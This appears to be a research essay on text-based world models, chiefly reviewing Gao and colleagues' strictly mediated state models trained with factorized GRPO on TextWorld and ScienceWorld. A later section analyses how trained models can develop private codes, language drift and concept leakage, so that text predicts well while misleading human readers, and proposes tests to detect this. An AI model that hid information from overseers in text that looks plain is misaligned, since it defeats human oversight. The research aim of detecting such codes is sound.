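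The derivation also needs the distance to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Gao and colleagues suggest 1 − F1 as one possible distance between textual states, but it breaks this rule. For example, a list containing only fact A is at distance 1 from a list containing only fact B. Each is at distance 1/3 from a list containing both facts, so the detour through that list is only 2/3 long. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to the F1 scores in their experiments.

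Even with a suitable distance, L < 1 makes the transition lose information. For example, two states might differ by one line, with in(key, drawer) in one and in(key, box) in the other. If the player goes west and L is less than 1, the new states must differ by less than one line, so they must be identical, and the key's location is lost in a single step. Other distances only delay the loss. Among texts of limited length, any distance has a smallest value above zero, and once repeated shrinking takes the difference below that value, the states are identical.

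Research on numerical states found the same conflict earlier. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, prove that networks whose updates shrink differences in this way can't have long-term memory, because a fixed number of recent inputs is enough to reproduce their predictions almost exactly. In practice, the effect of this restriction depended on the task. When Miller and Hardt imposed it on one common type of network, the network predicted music as well as before, but its perplexity at predicting the next word rose from 95.7 to 113.2 (lower is better).

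*The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) shows how quickly the influence of past inputs must fade. If each update multiplies the differences between states by 0.9, an input from 50 steps back keeps less than 0.6 percent of its initial influence. When the distant past matters more than this, accurate forecasting requires a factor closer to 1.

Forgetting can also be useful. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) requires shrinking updates so that a network loses its arbitrary starting state. That makes sense when new observations keep arriving to replace what the network forgets. But in a long prediction from a textual state, the only new inputs are actions, and the starting state contains everything the player has seen.

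A transition that has to preserve information about the key can't meet the condition L < 1, but its errors need not grow geometrically. If it copies unchanged facts exactly and never enlarges an existing difference, then L = 1 and the limit on its error grows linearly, by η per step. If it introduces one new error every 20 steps on average, a state that starts out correct would have at most 0.45 wrong lines on average after nine steps.

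## What did training on text games show?

Gao and colleagues trained models on two kinds of text game, some with a history bypass ("leaky") and some without one ("strictly mediated"). The strictly mediated models mostly predicted about as well as the leaky ones one step ahead, and their states overlapped more with the facts behind the next observation. The gap was larger several steps ahead. But the models differed in more than the bypass, and much of the long-range advantage came from extra rewards that shaped the text. The scores for the states also stayed low, for reasons that are only partly clear from the published figures.

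### The games and the data

Both environments are simulators that keep complete internal records, so a researcher can compare a textual state with facts the model never received. In the TextWorld games, the player explores up to 12 rooms, collects up to five ingredients, cuts and cooks them as a recipe requires, and prepares a meal. Côté and colleagues explain that the simulator generates each observation by inserting its stored facts into sentence templates. The templates also add filler, including complaints about TextWorld itself.

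*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the other environment, which simulates elementary school science. It has ten connected locations, up to 200 types of object, and 30 tasks on topics such as melting, electrical circuits and plant genetics. In one task, the player finds out whether a metal fork conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit with a light bulb. Some changes happen without any action by the player. Heat passes between objects in the same container, and a plant that gets no water dies. A transition in this environment therefore has to include these changes as well as the effects of the player's latest action.

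Automated players generated the data by following a known solution, acting at random, or mixing the two. They played 2,726 TextWorld games, averaging 45 steps, and 600 ScienceWorld games, averaging 33. Gao and colleagues set aside 439 of the TextWorld games and 60 of the ScienceWorld games for testing. Three Qwen language models, with 0.5, 4 and 32 billion parameters, learned only from recordings of the games and never played one themselves.

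### A tree of samples

Each training example has a history, an action and the observation that followed. It contains no correct state to imitate, so the training signal has to come from the predictions that a state leads to. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, is designed for this kind of problem. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

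Ordinary GRPO doesn't suit strict mediation, because it scores one continuous text written from one prompt. If the prompt contains the history, the history is still in the input when the model predicts the observation. Gao and colleagues therefore split the text into three separate prompts and arranged the samples as a tree, a method they call factorized GRPO.

The encoder writes four states from one history. The transition writes four next states for each state, and the decoder writes four observations for each next state. That makes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 texts. Only the 64 observations can be compared with what really happened, so scoring starts with them. Each next state gets the average score of its four observations, and each original state gets the average score of its four next states. Texts written from the same prompt form a group, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 groups.

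A smaller tree with two branches at each step shows the effect. Suppose the player is back in the study and the action is "open drawer".

| State from the encoder | Next state | Scores of its two observations | Next state's average | Encoder state's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the key | A | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Includes the key | B | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Omits the key | C | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
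| Omits the key | D | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two encoder states have an average score of 0.6, so training makes the one with the key more likely and the other less likely. Of the two observations that scored 0.5, the one from next state B becomes less likely because its group's average is 0.7, while the one from next state D becomes more likely because its group's average is 0.4. Training thus rewards the decoder according to how well it used the state it received, and penalizes only the encoder for omitting the key.

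Each example covers a single step, so the encoder gets no direct reward for recording the key when the player is in the pantry. It does get one when the player is in the study, because it writes its state before the action is known, and the action may be "open drawer". An encoder that learns from such steps to record what closed containers hold may also do so when the player is in other rooms.

The method isn't cheap. With the 4-billion-parameter model, each training step took 1.58 times as long as a step of ordinary GRPO.

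### Five rewards

The score of each observation combines five rewards. If both states on the branch have a valid format,

R = R_obs + 0.1 · (R_sup + R_dedup + R_abl)

and otherwise R = 0.5 · R_obs.

R_obs is observation F1. A rule-based program extracts facts from the predicted and the real observation, then computes

F1 = 2 × matching facts / (facts in the prediction + facts in the real observation)

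If opening the drawer reveals a key and a coin, the real observation contains three facts, counting open(drawer). A prediction that leaves out the coin contains two facts, both correct, and scores 0.8. The filler in the templates doesn't affect the score.

The format reward penalizes invalid states. A valid state is a list of facts without duplicates, each with a predicate and its arguments. In TextWorld, an argument can be at most three words long. The check doesn't cover whether a predicate is on the approved list or has the right number of arguments, so at(corridor) passes even though it omits who or what is in the corridor.

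The support reward, R_sup, is twice the share of facts in the predicted observation that also appear in the next state, minus the share that already appeared in the encoder's state. Suppose the decoder predicts open(drawer) and in(key, drawer). The next state contains both facts and the encoder's state contained only the second, so the reward is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The subtraction is meant to reward the transition for adding what the action changed, but it also gives a slightly higher reward when the transition corrects a mislabelled state than when the encoder's state is correct. If the encoder had written in(key, box) and the transition had changed it back to in(key, drawer), the encoder's state would have contained neither fact and the reward would have been 2.

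R_dedup, the deduplication reward, discourages repetition and contradiction. A program turns each fact into a short sentence, and a separate language model judges whether either sentence in a pair implies or contradicts the other. The reward is the share of pairs with no implication or contradiction. A state of 14 facts has 91 pairs, so listing the drawer as both open and closed lowers that state's score by only 0.011.

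The ablation reward, R_abl, is the share of facts in the next state that are necessary under the deletion test. Gao and colleagues recognise that this test is local. When the player walks from the pantry to the kitchen, the test counts in(key, drawer) as unnecessary, although the player may need it later. So they apply the reward only late in training and with a small weight.

The test can also miss necessary facts when observations are long. If deleting a fact from the state removes only that fact from an otherwise perfect prediction of n facts, F1 falls by 1/(2n − 1). This is 0.053 for n = 10, just above the threshold of 0.05, but 0.048 for n = 11, so the test counts the fact as unnecessary even though the prediction needed it. Some ScienceWorld observations need 30 facts or more.

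None of the five rewards compares a state with the simulator's records. The support reward compares the state with the model's own prediction, so a false state and a false prediction that agree receive the full support reward and lose reward only on R_obs.

### The comparison models

Gao and colleagues compared their strict textual model with three others. The stateless model predicts from the whole history and is trained to imitate recorded observations. The leaky model receives the history and writes a state, a next state and a predicted observation in a single reply. It is trained with ordinary GRPO. The third model uses strict mediation, but its state is numerical and consists of a fixed number of vectors placed at the start of the decoder's input.

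The comparison between the leaky and strict textual models doesn't isolate the effect of the bypass, because the models also differ in training method and prompts. For example, the leaky model's prompt includes complete worked examples, one with a state of only three facts. Gao and colleagues don't say whether the leaky model received the support, deduplication and ablation rewards. If it didn't, some of the difference between the models may come from those rewards.

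State F1 uses the same formula as observation F1. For a room description, the needed facts are the player's location, the visible objects and their condition, the contents of open containers, and the exits. For a command such as "take apple", only the facts reflected in the reply count as needed.

### One step ahead

The strict model's advantage was greatest for complex observations, which needed at least 4 facts in TextWorld or at least 30 in ScienceWorld.

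| Environment | Parameters | Observation F1, leaky | Observation F1, strict | State F1, leaky | State F1, strict | Gain in state F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 0.5 billion | 0.402 | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.221 | 30% |
| TextWorld | 4 billion | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 | 21% |
| TextWorld | 32 billion | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 | 25% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5 billion | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.102 | 46% |
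| ScienceWorld | 4 billion | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 | 57% |
| ScienceWorld | 32 billion | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 | 50% |

The TextWorld rows are the best evidence for the claim about history bypasses. The two models predict almost equally well, but the strict model's states score 21 to 30 percent higher, so comparing prediction scores alone would not have shown the difference. Including easier observations (at least 2 facts in TextWorld or 5 in ScienceWorld) reduces the gain to between 5 and 9 percent.

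The headline gain of 57 percent comes from a row in which the strict model's observation F1 is twice the leaky model's, so comparing their predictions would already have shown which model was better. Among one-step comparisons where the two models' prediction scores differ by at most 0.02, the largest gain in state F1 is 30 percent.

The strict model also matched the length of its states more closely to the number of facts needed. Gao and colleagues compared how much each state shortened the history with how much a list of only the needed facts would have shortened it. The correlation was 0.62 for the strict model and 0.18 for the leaky one, whose states were often too short when an observation needed many facts.

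In the 4-billion-parameter ScienceWorld row, the strict model also beat the stateless model, which scored 0.562. Gao and colleagues describe the stateless model as an upper bound on one-step prediction because it has the whole history. The strict model's higher score suggests that the stateless model had not learned all it could. In a follow-up four months later, Wang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same number of ScienceWorld games, and a version that predicts directly from the history reached 0.970 over all the test observations. They scored numbers a little more leniently and used different test steps, but scores higher than those reported in June are clearly possible.

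Accurate prediction doesn't require a written state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that receives the whole history and outputs only the next observation and whether the task is complete. It got both exactly right 70.6 percent of the time in TextWorld and 98.6 percent in ScienceWorld. It was trained on 40,000 games in each environment and, in ScienceWorld, also received a full description of the starting situation.

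### Nine steps ahead

The next table gives the TextWorld results for the 4-billion-parameter models predicting one, five and nine steps ahead without new observations.

| Model | Observation F1 after 1, 5 and 9 steps | State F1 after 1, 5 and 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0.728, 0.600, 0.505 | none |
| Strict, numerical state | 0.678, 0.512, 0.402 | none |
| Leaky, textual state | 0.693, 0.549, 0.433 | 0.290, 0.201, 0.106 |
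| Strict, textual state | 0.729, 0.608, 0.570 | 0.305, 0.277, 0.210 |

After nine steps, the strict model's state F1 is 98 percent higher than the leaky model's. (The paper's introduction gives 80 percent, but the results imply 98.) The percentage is large partly because the leaky model's score is low. The strict model's states also get worse, with F1 falling from 0.305 to 0.210. In ScienceWorld, the strict model of the same size scored 0.418 after nine steps, against 0.218 for the leaky one.

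The test for long predictions used fewer examples, so its scores are less precise. After one step, none of the six differences in state F1 (three model sizes in two environments) reaches two standard errors, assuming the errors of the two models are independent. The nine-step difference in the table is about four standard errors. But for the smallest model, the nine-step differences in both environments could easily be due to chance.

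Strict mediation alone can't explain why the strict textual model declined less, because the numerical model is also strictly mediated and its observation F1 fell by 0.276 over the nine steps. The leaky model's fell by 0.260 and the strict textual model's by 0.159. The numerical model was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether the text or the training made the difference.

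### Which rewards mattered

Gao and colleagues also added the rewards one at a time, again with the 4-billion-parameter model on TextWorld. The last column shows how many times longer the history was than the state.

| Rewards | Observation F1 after 1, 5 and 9 steps | History length / state length |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0.733, 0.494, 0.408 | not given |
| + format | 0.685, 0.468, 0.345 | 47.8 |
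| + support | 0.730, 0.597, 0.541 | 24.3 |
| + deduplication | 0.729, 0.607, 0.562 | 46.2 |
| + ablation | 0.729, 0.608, 0.570 | 58.2 |

Rewarding only the observation gave the highest one-step score, 0.733, but most of the states were invalid. The difference between 0.733 and 0.729 is well within the margin of error, so a valid format seems to neither hurt nor help one-step prediction. The readable list of facts came from the other rewards, because rewarding only the prediction of the next observation does nothing to encourage it.

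In the nine-step results, the strict model trained with the observation reward alone scored 0.408, no better than the leaky model's 0.433 and below the stateless model's 0.505. The support reward raised the score most, from 0.345 to 0.541. The last two rewards together added 0.029, which is within the margin of error.

A likely reason is that the decoder receives the action as well as the next state. If the transition copies closed(drawer) unchanged after "open drawer", the decoder can still use the action to write "You open the drawer", so the one-step prediction is right. But the state still lists the drawer as closed, which will make later predictions worse. The support reward penalises this because open(drawer) is in the prediction but not in the next state.

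The strict model's long-range advantage therefore depends heavily on the support reward. Training the leaky model with the same extra rewards would show how much of the advantage comes from strict mediation. The experiment that added the rewards one by one reports only observation F1, so it doesn't show whether the rewards made the states more accurate.

### Why the state scores are low

After one step in TextWorld, the 4-billion-parameter strict model scores 0.729 on observation F1 but only 0.305 on state F1. State F1 also counts true but unneeded facts as errors, so the lower score doesn't mean that 70 percent of the model's statements are false.

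The pantry's list of 13 facts shows how strong this effect is. After "go west", a perfect transition changes the player's location and leaves the other 12 facts alone. The description of the kitchen needs only five of the 13: where the player is, where the cupboard is, that it is closed, and how the kitchen connects to the rooms on either side. The state is entirely true and contains everything needed, but its F1 is 2 × 5 / (13 + 5) = 0.56. If the player then opens the cupboard and finds it empty, the reply may reflect only open(cupboard), and a perfect state scores 2 × 1 / (13 + 1) = 0.14.

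The decoder can also predict facts that the state doesn't contain. For example, after "take cheese", it can predict most of the reply from the action alone. This raises observation F1 without raising state F1.

Unneeded facts probably don't account for the whole shortfall, though. With all five rewards, the history was on average 58 times longer than the state. At that ratio, the state for a 1,000-word history would hold five or six three-word facts. A state of six true facts that included four needed ones would score 0.8, but the model averaged 0.329 on observations that needed at least four. Many of its states must have left out needed facts, included false ones, or used words the scoring program didn't match.

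State F1 can't distinguish these cases. A state of 17 true facts that includes all three needed ones scores 0.30. So does a state of ten facts in which three match the ten needed ones and the other seven are false. Only the first would be safe to read. Two figures would tell them apart: the share of the statements that are true according to the complete records, and the share of the needed facts that the state contains. Gao and colleagues saved the complete records for every step but report only the combined score.

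### The fried cookbook

Gao and colleagues print only one pair of states, and it shows that a state can support a better prediction and still read badly. The player spends some time in a bathroom trying commands that fail, then walks east into a corridor. The next action is "look", and the real observation describes a corridor with an open patio door to the south and exits to the north and west.

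The leaky model writes at(P, bathroom) and carrying(cookbook), and predicts a description of the bathroom. The strict model writes six facts. Two place the kitchen north of the corridor, with a clear passage between the rooms. The other four are at(corridor), in(cookbook), on(toilet) and fried(cookbook).

From this state, the model correctly predicts a corridor with an exit to the north, but it omits the patio door and the western exit and adds a light bulb that isn't there. Most of the prediction's wording comes from a sample kitchen description in the decoder's prompt, with the light bulb in place of a fridge.

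The facts at(corridor), in(cookbook) and on(toilet) in the strict state each lack an argument, so a reader can't tell what is in the corridor, what the cookbook is in, or what is on the toilet. According to an earlier observation, nothing was on the toilet. The fact fried(cookbook) is complete and clear, but absurd. Its format is valid and the prediction doesn't mention the cookbook, so neither the format check nor the observation reward would remove it. The ablation reward only weakly discourages such facts.

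The leaky model's prediction was wrong as well as its state, so this isn't a case of a good prediction hiding a poor state. The model predicted the bathroom even though it had the history, in which the latest observation described the corridor. The pair is only one example, so we can't tell much from it about how common either kind of error is.

### A borrowed vocabulary

The facts in these states are easy to understand largely because people chose the words. The TextWorld prompts list the permitted predicates, briefly define each one, and allow no others. The list follows the simulator's vocabulary, so training started with a readable language for describing the game. The model still sometimes departed from the list. For example, the leaky state above contains "carrying", which isn't on it. The approved form is in(cookbook, I), where "I" stands for the player's inventory.

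Gao and colleagues say that strict mediation doesn't require a fixed vocabulary and that they used one to compare states with the simulator's records. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues dropped the fixed vocabulary and let the model choose its own labels in ScienceWorld, where its best one-step score from a textual state was 0.964. But their model first learned to imitate states written by a larger language model, GPT-5.2, so it didn't develop its readable style on its own either.

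The June results are about short lists of facts in a supplied vocabulary, and no person was asked to read them. Training a model to write free prose in the same way would be harder, because the support and ablation rewards depend on a program that extracts facts from the text. This is practical when a simulator writes its observations from templates. For less structured text, Gao and colleagues suggest using a learned measure of similarity or a language model as the judge.

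## Can a state predict well and still mislead its reader?

A state can predict well and still mislead its reader if the encoder and the decoder share a private code, as the swapped containers showed. Small networks trained to communicate have drifted into such codes, even after starting out in English. Large pretrained models seem less prone to this under light training, but the evidence for textual states is indirect.

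### A flat with two names swapped

Suppose a flat has four rooms. The corridor is in the middle, with the kitchen to the north, the bathroom to the west and the bedroom to the east. The player has seen all four and is back in the corridor. One model describes the flat in the ordinary way, and another swaps the words "kitchen" and "bathroom" in all its states. (The table leaves out the bedroom, which both models describe correctly.)

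| | Ordinary model | Model with swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| State from the encoder | at(P, corridor), north_of(kitchen, corridor), at(stove, kitchen), west_of(bathroom, corridor), at(toilet, bathroom) | at(P, corridor), north_of(bathroom, corridor), at(stove, bathroom), west_of(kitchen, corridor), at(toilet, kitchen) |
| Change after "go north" | at(P, kitchen) | at(P, bathroom) |
| Predicted observation | "You are in the kitchen. There is a stove here. An exit leads south." | "You are in the kitchen. There is a stove here. An exit leads south." |

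Both predictions are right, so both models get the same score. But anyone who uses the second state to find the kitchen will walk west into the bathroom. A stove in a bathroom might make a reader suspicious, but if the code also swaps "stove" and "toilet", the list describes a normal flat, and only the history or the game's records would show that it is false.

The same thing works with any reversible code. Let c(s) be the coded version of state s. The new encoder writes c(s) wherever the old one wrote s. The new transition removes the code, updates the state as before and puts the code back, and the new decoder removes the code before predicting. If q′ stands for the new model's probabilities, then

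Σₛ q′(c(s) | h) · q′(o | c(s), a) = Σₛ q(s | h) · q(o | s, a)

for every history and action. The codes also cancel between steps, so longer predictions stay the same too. Observation F1, log loss and the missing information don't change at all.

There are 24 ways to assign four names to four rooms. With 12 rooms, the most in Gao and colleagues' games, there are 479,001,600. Prediction scores can't distinguish the correct assignment from the others, so they determine a state only up to a reversible change of code. They determine even less about statements the decoder ignores, such as fried(cookbook).

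Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call a closely related problem a reasoning shortcut. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), α relabels the network's concepts c, and β turns concepts into an output. The relabelling goes unnoticed when the output stays the same, so that β(α(c)) = β(c). For example, a network might read two handwritten digits and pass them to a program that adds them. If the only feedback is that the sum should be 10, nine pairs fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out.

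More examples can help if the program is fixed. With a fixed adding step, a network that reads 4 as 8 will get the sum of two 4s wrong. But if the adding step is also learned, it can learn to undo the swap. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) studies models that learn both parts, which are closer to a textual world model.

A consistent swap can be repaired. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), researchers can match shuffled concepts with labelled examples afterwards, unless the network has merged two concepts into one. Similarly, someone with the game's records could write a dictionary for the swapped flat, but a player with only the state wouldn't know they needed one.

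### Agents that drifted away from English

This kind of swap has happened in practice. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one network translate French picture captions into English and a second translate that English into German. Both networks had first learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them together, with rewards based only on the German output.

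BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Much of the English was ungrammatical, but some words had also changed meaning. In 35 captions where the human translation had "child", one model wrote "punk" 15 times. In the published examples, the second network turned "punk" back into "Kind", the German for "child".

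Most of the improvement didn't require drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first network and trained only the second, they still got about three quarters of the gain, with a German score of 22.37.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could understand messages that neural networks send each other. A speaker network saw two similar pictures and described one of them, and a listener had to pick the right one. Pairs of networks that invented their own language succeeded 98 percent of the time. Human listeners given the same messages were right 50 percent of the time, which is chance.

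People picked the right picture 78 percent of the time when they used captions from a speaker model trained only on human captions. After the speaker was trained further with a network listener, people's accuracy fell to 62 percent. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original captioning model raised it only to 69 percent.

In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose, the network listener scored 88 percent and people scored 92. When training also changed how both networks processed the pictures, the listener's score rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88. The fall for people is about two standard errors, so chance may explain part of it. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only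 guess, but training had given the sentence some further meaning for the two networks.

### True statements that carry something extra

"Mike has a hat" differs from the swapped rooms because the sentence is true. Similar cases occur in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named, such as "increased tremors", and then use only those concepts to predict the result, such as a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. The concepts play the same role as the state under strict mediation. Researchers call it leakage when the concepts' values also carry information about something else.

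*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily a state can predict well and still mislead its reader. A network was trained to give the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, using only pictures of other digits. A second network then used those two probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Since no digit was a 4 or a 5, the second network should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The first network had never been trained to tell odd digits from even ones, but its probabilities reflected how much each digit looked like a 4 or a 5, which helped the second network to do so.

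Leakage can also conceal a missing concept. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the result depended on three yes-or-no concepts, but the bottleneck model had slots for only two. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two numbers must have contained information about the third concept. Training the concepts separately, adding unnamed slots and removing correlations between concepts all failed to stop leakage completely. Even yes-or-no values could leak information when there were enough of them.

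Text, too, can carry information that its ordinary meaning doesn't express. So a good prediction may show that the state contains the information about the key, even though no reader could find it.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the result with how much its true value reveals. Scores across four designs ranged from 0.0017 to 0.1084. The lowest came from a design that predicts the result from the image instead of the concepts, so putting extra information into the concepts would have done little to improve its predictions. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the design cannot bypass the concepts when it predicts the result.

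Leakage also has defenders, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggests. When the named concepts are too few for the task, the leaked information can make the prediction possible. That is a good argument for accepting leakage in a model built for accuracy, but leakage doesn't help a reader who has to find the reason for a prediction in the text.

### What keeps words tied to their meanings

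Several features of a model's design and training make private codes less likely.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A private code at the start of training | A gradual move towards one |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | Large or frequent changes in wording | Changes that earn more reward than they cost |
| Fixed vocabulary | Invented words | Swaps between permitted words |
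| Decoder trained separately from the encoder | Codes that the two develop together | Text that exploits the decoder's own misreadings |
| Reward for matching words in the state and the observation | Swaps in facts that the observation mentions | Swaps in other facts |
| Labelled examples of correct states | Swaps in the words they cover | Swaps in words they don't cover |

Pretraining gives the encoder and decoder a common language that is hard to change. If the encoder starts writing "bathroom" for the kitchen before the decoder has adapted, predictions get worse and training tends to reverse the change. This protection may be weaker when one network both writes and reads the state, as in Gao and colleagues' system, because a single update can change how the network writes a word and how it reads it. *TimeSRL* (2026), which makes predictions about mental health from written summaries of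 behaviour, also uses one network for both. Its designers expect distorted summaries to worsen predictions, but they may not if the network learns to correct for the distortion.

A drift penalty can apply to fluency alone or to meaning as well. Lee and colleagues first penalised messages that were unlikely as English, regardless of the French source. That rule would accept "democracy is a political system" as a translation of a caption about elephants. With a language model trained on Wikipedia, the penalty raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63. Adding a reward for messages that matched the picture raised it to 23.65, and the researchers no longer saw swaps like "punk" for "child".

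Gao and colleagues penalise differences from a frozen copy of the original model that receives the same prompt. This also discourages changes in meaning, since the original model would rarely write "bathroom" after reading about a kitchen. If the original model did so one time in a thousand, a model that always did so would incur a penalty of about ten bits each time, multiplied by the penalty's weight. Whether that prevents the swap depends on the weight and on how much the swap would increase the reward.

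Such penalties need not reduce accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the two constraints together also improved the German score, from 24.51 to 27.87. Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach, but their measure of drift includes the model's answers as well as its reasoning. Because people sometimes write wrong answers, a model that always answers correctly counts as infinitely far from human language. The theorem therefore doesn't show that using words in their ordinary sense lowers the reward.

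A fixed vocabulary would not help with the swapped flat, because Gao and colleagues' list covers predicates such as "north_of", while the names of rooms and objects come from the game.

A separate decoder can't adapt to the way the encoder writes. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) used one in a case study in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*. Their encoder summarises what a student knows, and a frozen decoder predicts the student's answers from the summary alone. To check that an ordinary model can use such summaries, they gave GPT-4o correct descriptions of simulated students, and it predicted the answers with 98 percent accuracy.

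A frozen decoder doesn't guarantee a true summary, though. Berthon and van der Schaar print a summary that mentions trouble multiplying by 6 or 7, when the simulated student had trouble only with 6. An encoder can also learn the quirks of a particular reader. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained four speakers with a frozen listener, one succeeded 80 percent of the time with that listener but only 68 percent with people. The best speaker succeeded 88 percent of the time with the listener and 87 percent with people.

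The support reward is based on matching words. It discourages the swapped flat at the start of training, but it would be much less effective once the decoder had learned the swap. Correctly writing "kitchen" would then make the decoder describe the bathroom. That mistake could reduce the observation reward by a full point, while the support reward can add at most 0.2.

**Labelled examples** settle meanings directly. In the digit problem, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses one labelled picture of each digit to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. Wang and colleagues did something similar for textual states by training their model to imitate states written by GPT-5.2. Sullivan and Koller prove that training by imitation puts a finite limit on drift, although the limit could be high.

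### Giving the state to a different reader

A researcher can look for private codes by changing the text or the reader and seeing whether the prediction survives.

The simplest test is to paraphrase the state. If the decoder predicts well from "The stove is in the kitchen" but not from "The kitchen contains the stove", it relies on something other than the meaning. But this test could easily miss the swapped flat, because a paraphrase of north_of(bathroom, corridor) would probably still contain the word "bathroom", which the decoder would still treat as the kitchen.

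A different model, such as the original pretrained one, would expose the swap. Given the second state and the action "go north", it would predict a bathroom, and its score would fall sharply. A weak model might also do badly with a clear state, so the researcher should first test it on correct states built from the game's records. A model could guess that a kitchen contains a stove even if the state omitted it, so the test should also include unusual arrangements it couldn't guess, such as a stove in the bedroom.

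Sullivan and Koller ran a test like this on the written reasoning of small models trained on school mathematics problems. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten different points and had three other models guess the answer it was leading to. These three models didn't see the problem, so they couldn't solve it independently. Sullivan and Koller scored each guess by whether it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

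In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any stated answer from one model's reasoning and gave the rest to several other models. On medical calculations, this raised agreement between models from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent. The models also converged on the same wrong answers, so the text influenced them even when it was mistaken. But agreement among readers doesn't show that they understood the text as the writer used it, so the researcher also has to compare their answers with the writer's.

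People are the most relevant readers, and a study can test them without asking for their opinions. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, listeners had to use a message to choose a picture. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation test would serve the same purpose for a textual state.

### Do pretrained models drift in practice?

One reply to the recoding argument is that light training of a pretrained model will rarely lead to recoding. The main support comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that when a new task has several solutions, reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest to the original model's behaviour. This is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's proof that drift has no upper limit, because the proof concerns how much drift the reward permits, not how much training usually produces.

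Gao and colleagues trained lightly, with one pass through the data, a low learning rate, and a drift penalty that kept the model near its starting point. Their state F1 scores are also evidence that the states weren't written entirely in a private code. If a state swapped the words "kitchen" and "bathroom", none of its facts about the kitchen would match the game's records, and its F1 for a description of the kitchen would be zero. The largest strict model scored 0.624 on complex ScienceWorld observations, so it must have used many words in their ordinary sense. A few of its errors could still come from words with private meanings.

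The earlier examples of drift also came from much smaller networks with far less pretraining. Lee and colleagues' translators had a single layer of 256 units. But modern models can drift too. Sullivan and Koller trained Llama and Gemma models of about a billion parameters, and the models' reasoning was harder for other models to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on worked solutions. This was true even between models that differed only in their random seed. These runs made only one or two passes through the data.

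Qwen, the third model, showed almost no drift. Before training, it could solve about 61 percent of the problems, compared with 8 percent for Llama and 3 percent for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new, though three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule. A result from Pal and colleagues doesn't fit this rule neatly. Reinforcement learning raised a Llama model's accuracy on medical calculations from 12 to 45 percent, and other models given its reasoning agreed with one another more often than before.

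The reply is therefore fairly convincing for text games, because the observations use familiar names for rooms, drawers and stoves, and a pretrained model can copy those names into its state. It is less convincing for long training on a subject where ordinary language has no word for what the model needs to record. It also gives little reason to rule out isolated changes, because a model can stay close to its original behaviour on average while using one important word in a private sense, as "punk" was used for "child".

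A direct test would be easy to run on Gao and colleagues' models. The original model could read the trained encoder's states and make the same predictions. If it scored much worse than the trained decoder, that would be a reason to look for private meanings. Their paper doesn't report such a test.

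## What happens when numerical states are translated into text?

Most world models still keep their states as numbers, which people can read only after they are translated into text. The translations produced so far contain a lot of real information but also many false statements, especially when training rewards the text only for helping a model rebuild the numbers.

### Plans in sentences

Dreamer agents plan by predicting a sequence of numerical states. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) built a translator for these plans, called Somniloquy. In their main tests, it takes 16 predicted states and describes in English what the agent will do and how its surroundings will change.

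The translator learned from examples produced while the agent explored a simulator. A hand-written program called the narrator read the simulator's internal records and described what had happened, and the translator learned to write the same description from the numerical states alone. After training, the translator needs neither the narrator nor the records.

Barker and Leonetti tested the translator by having it describe a plan, letting the agent carry the plan out, and comparing the description with the narrator's account of what happened. They measured the overlap with BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores stayed high throughout training in Crafter, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. They were lower and more variable in a simulated kitchen, though still good. A third environment had teleporters that sent the agent to random places, so no single description could be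 reliably right. There, the researchers translated 30 predictions from the same starting point and found that the frequency of each outcome only approximately matched its true probability.

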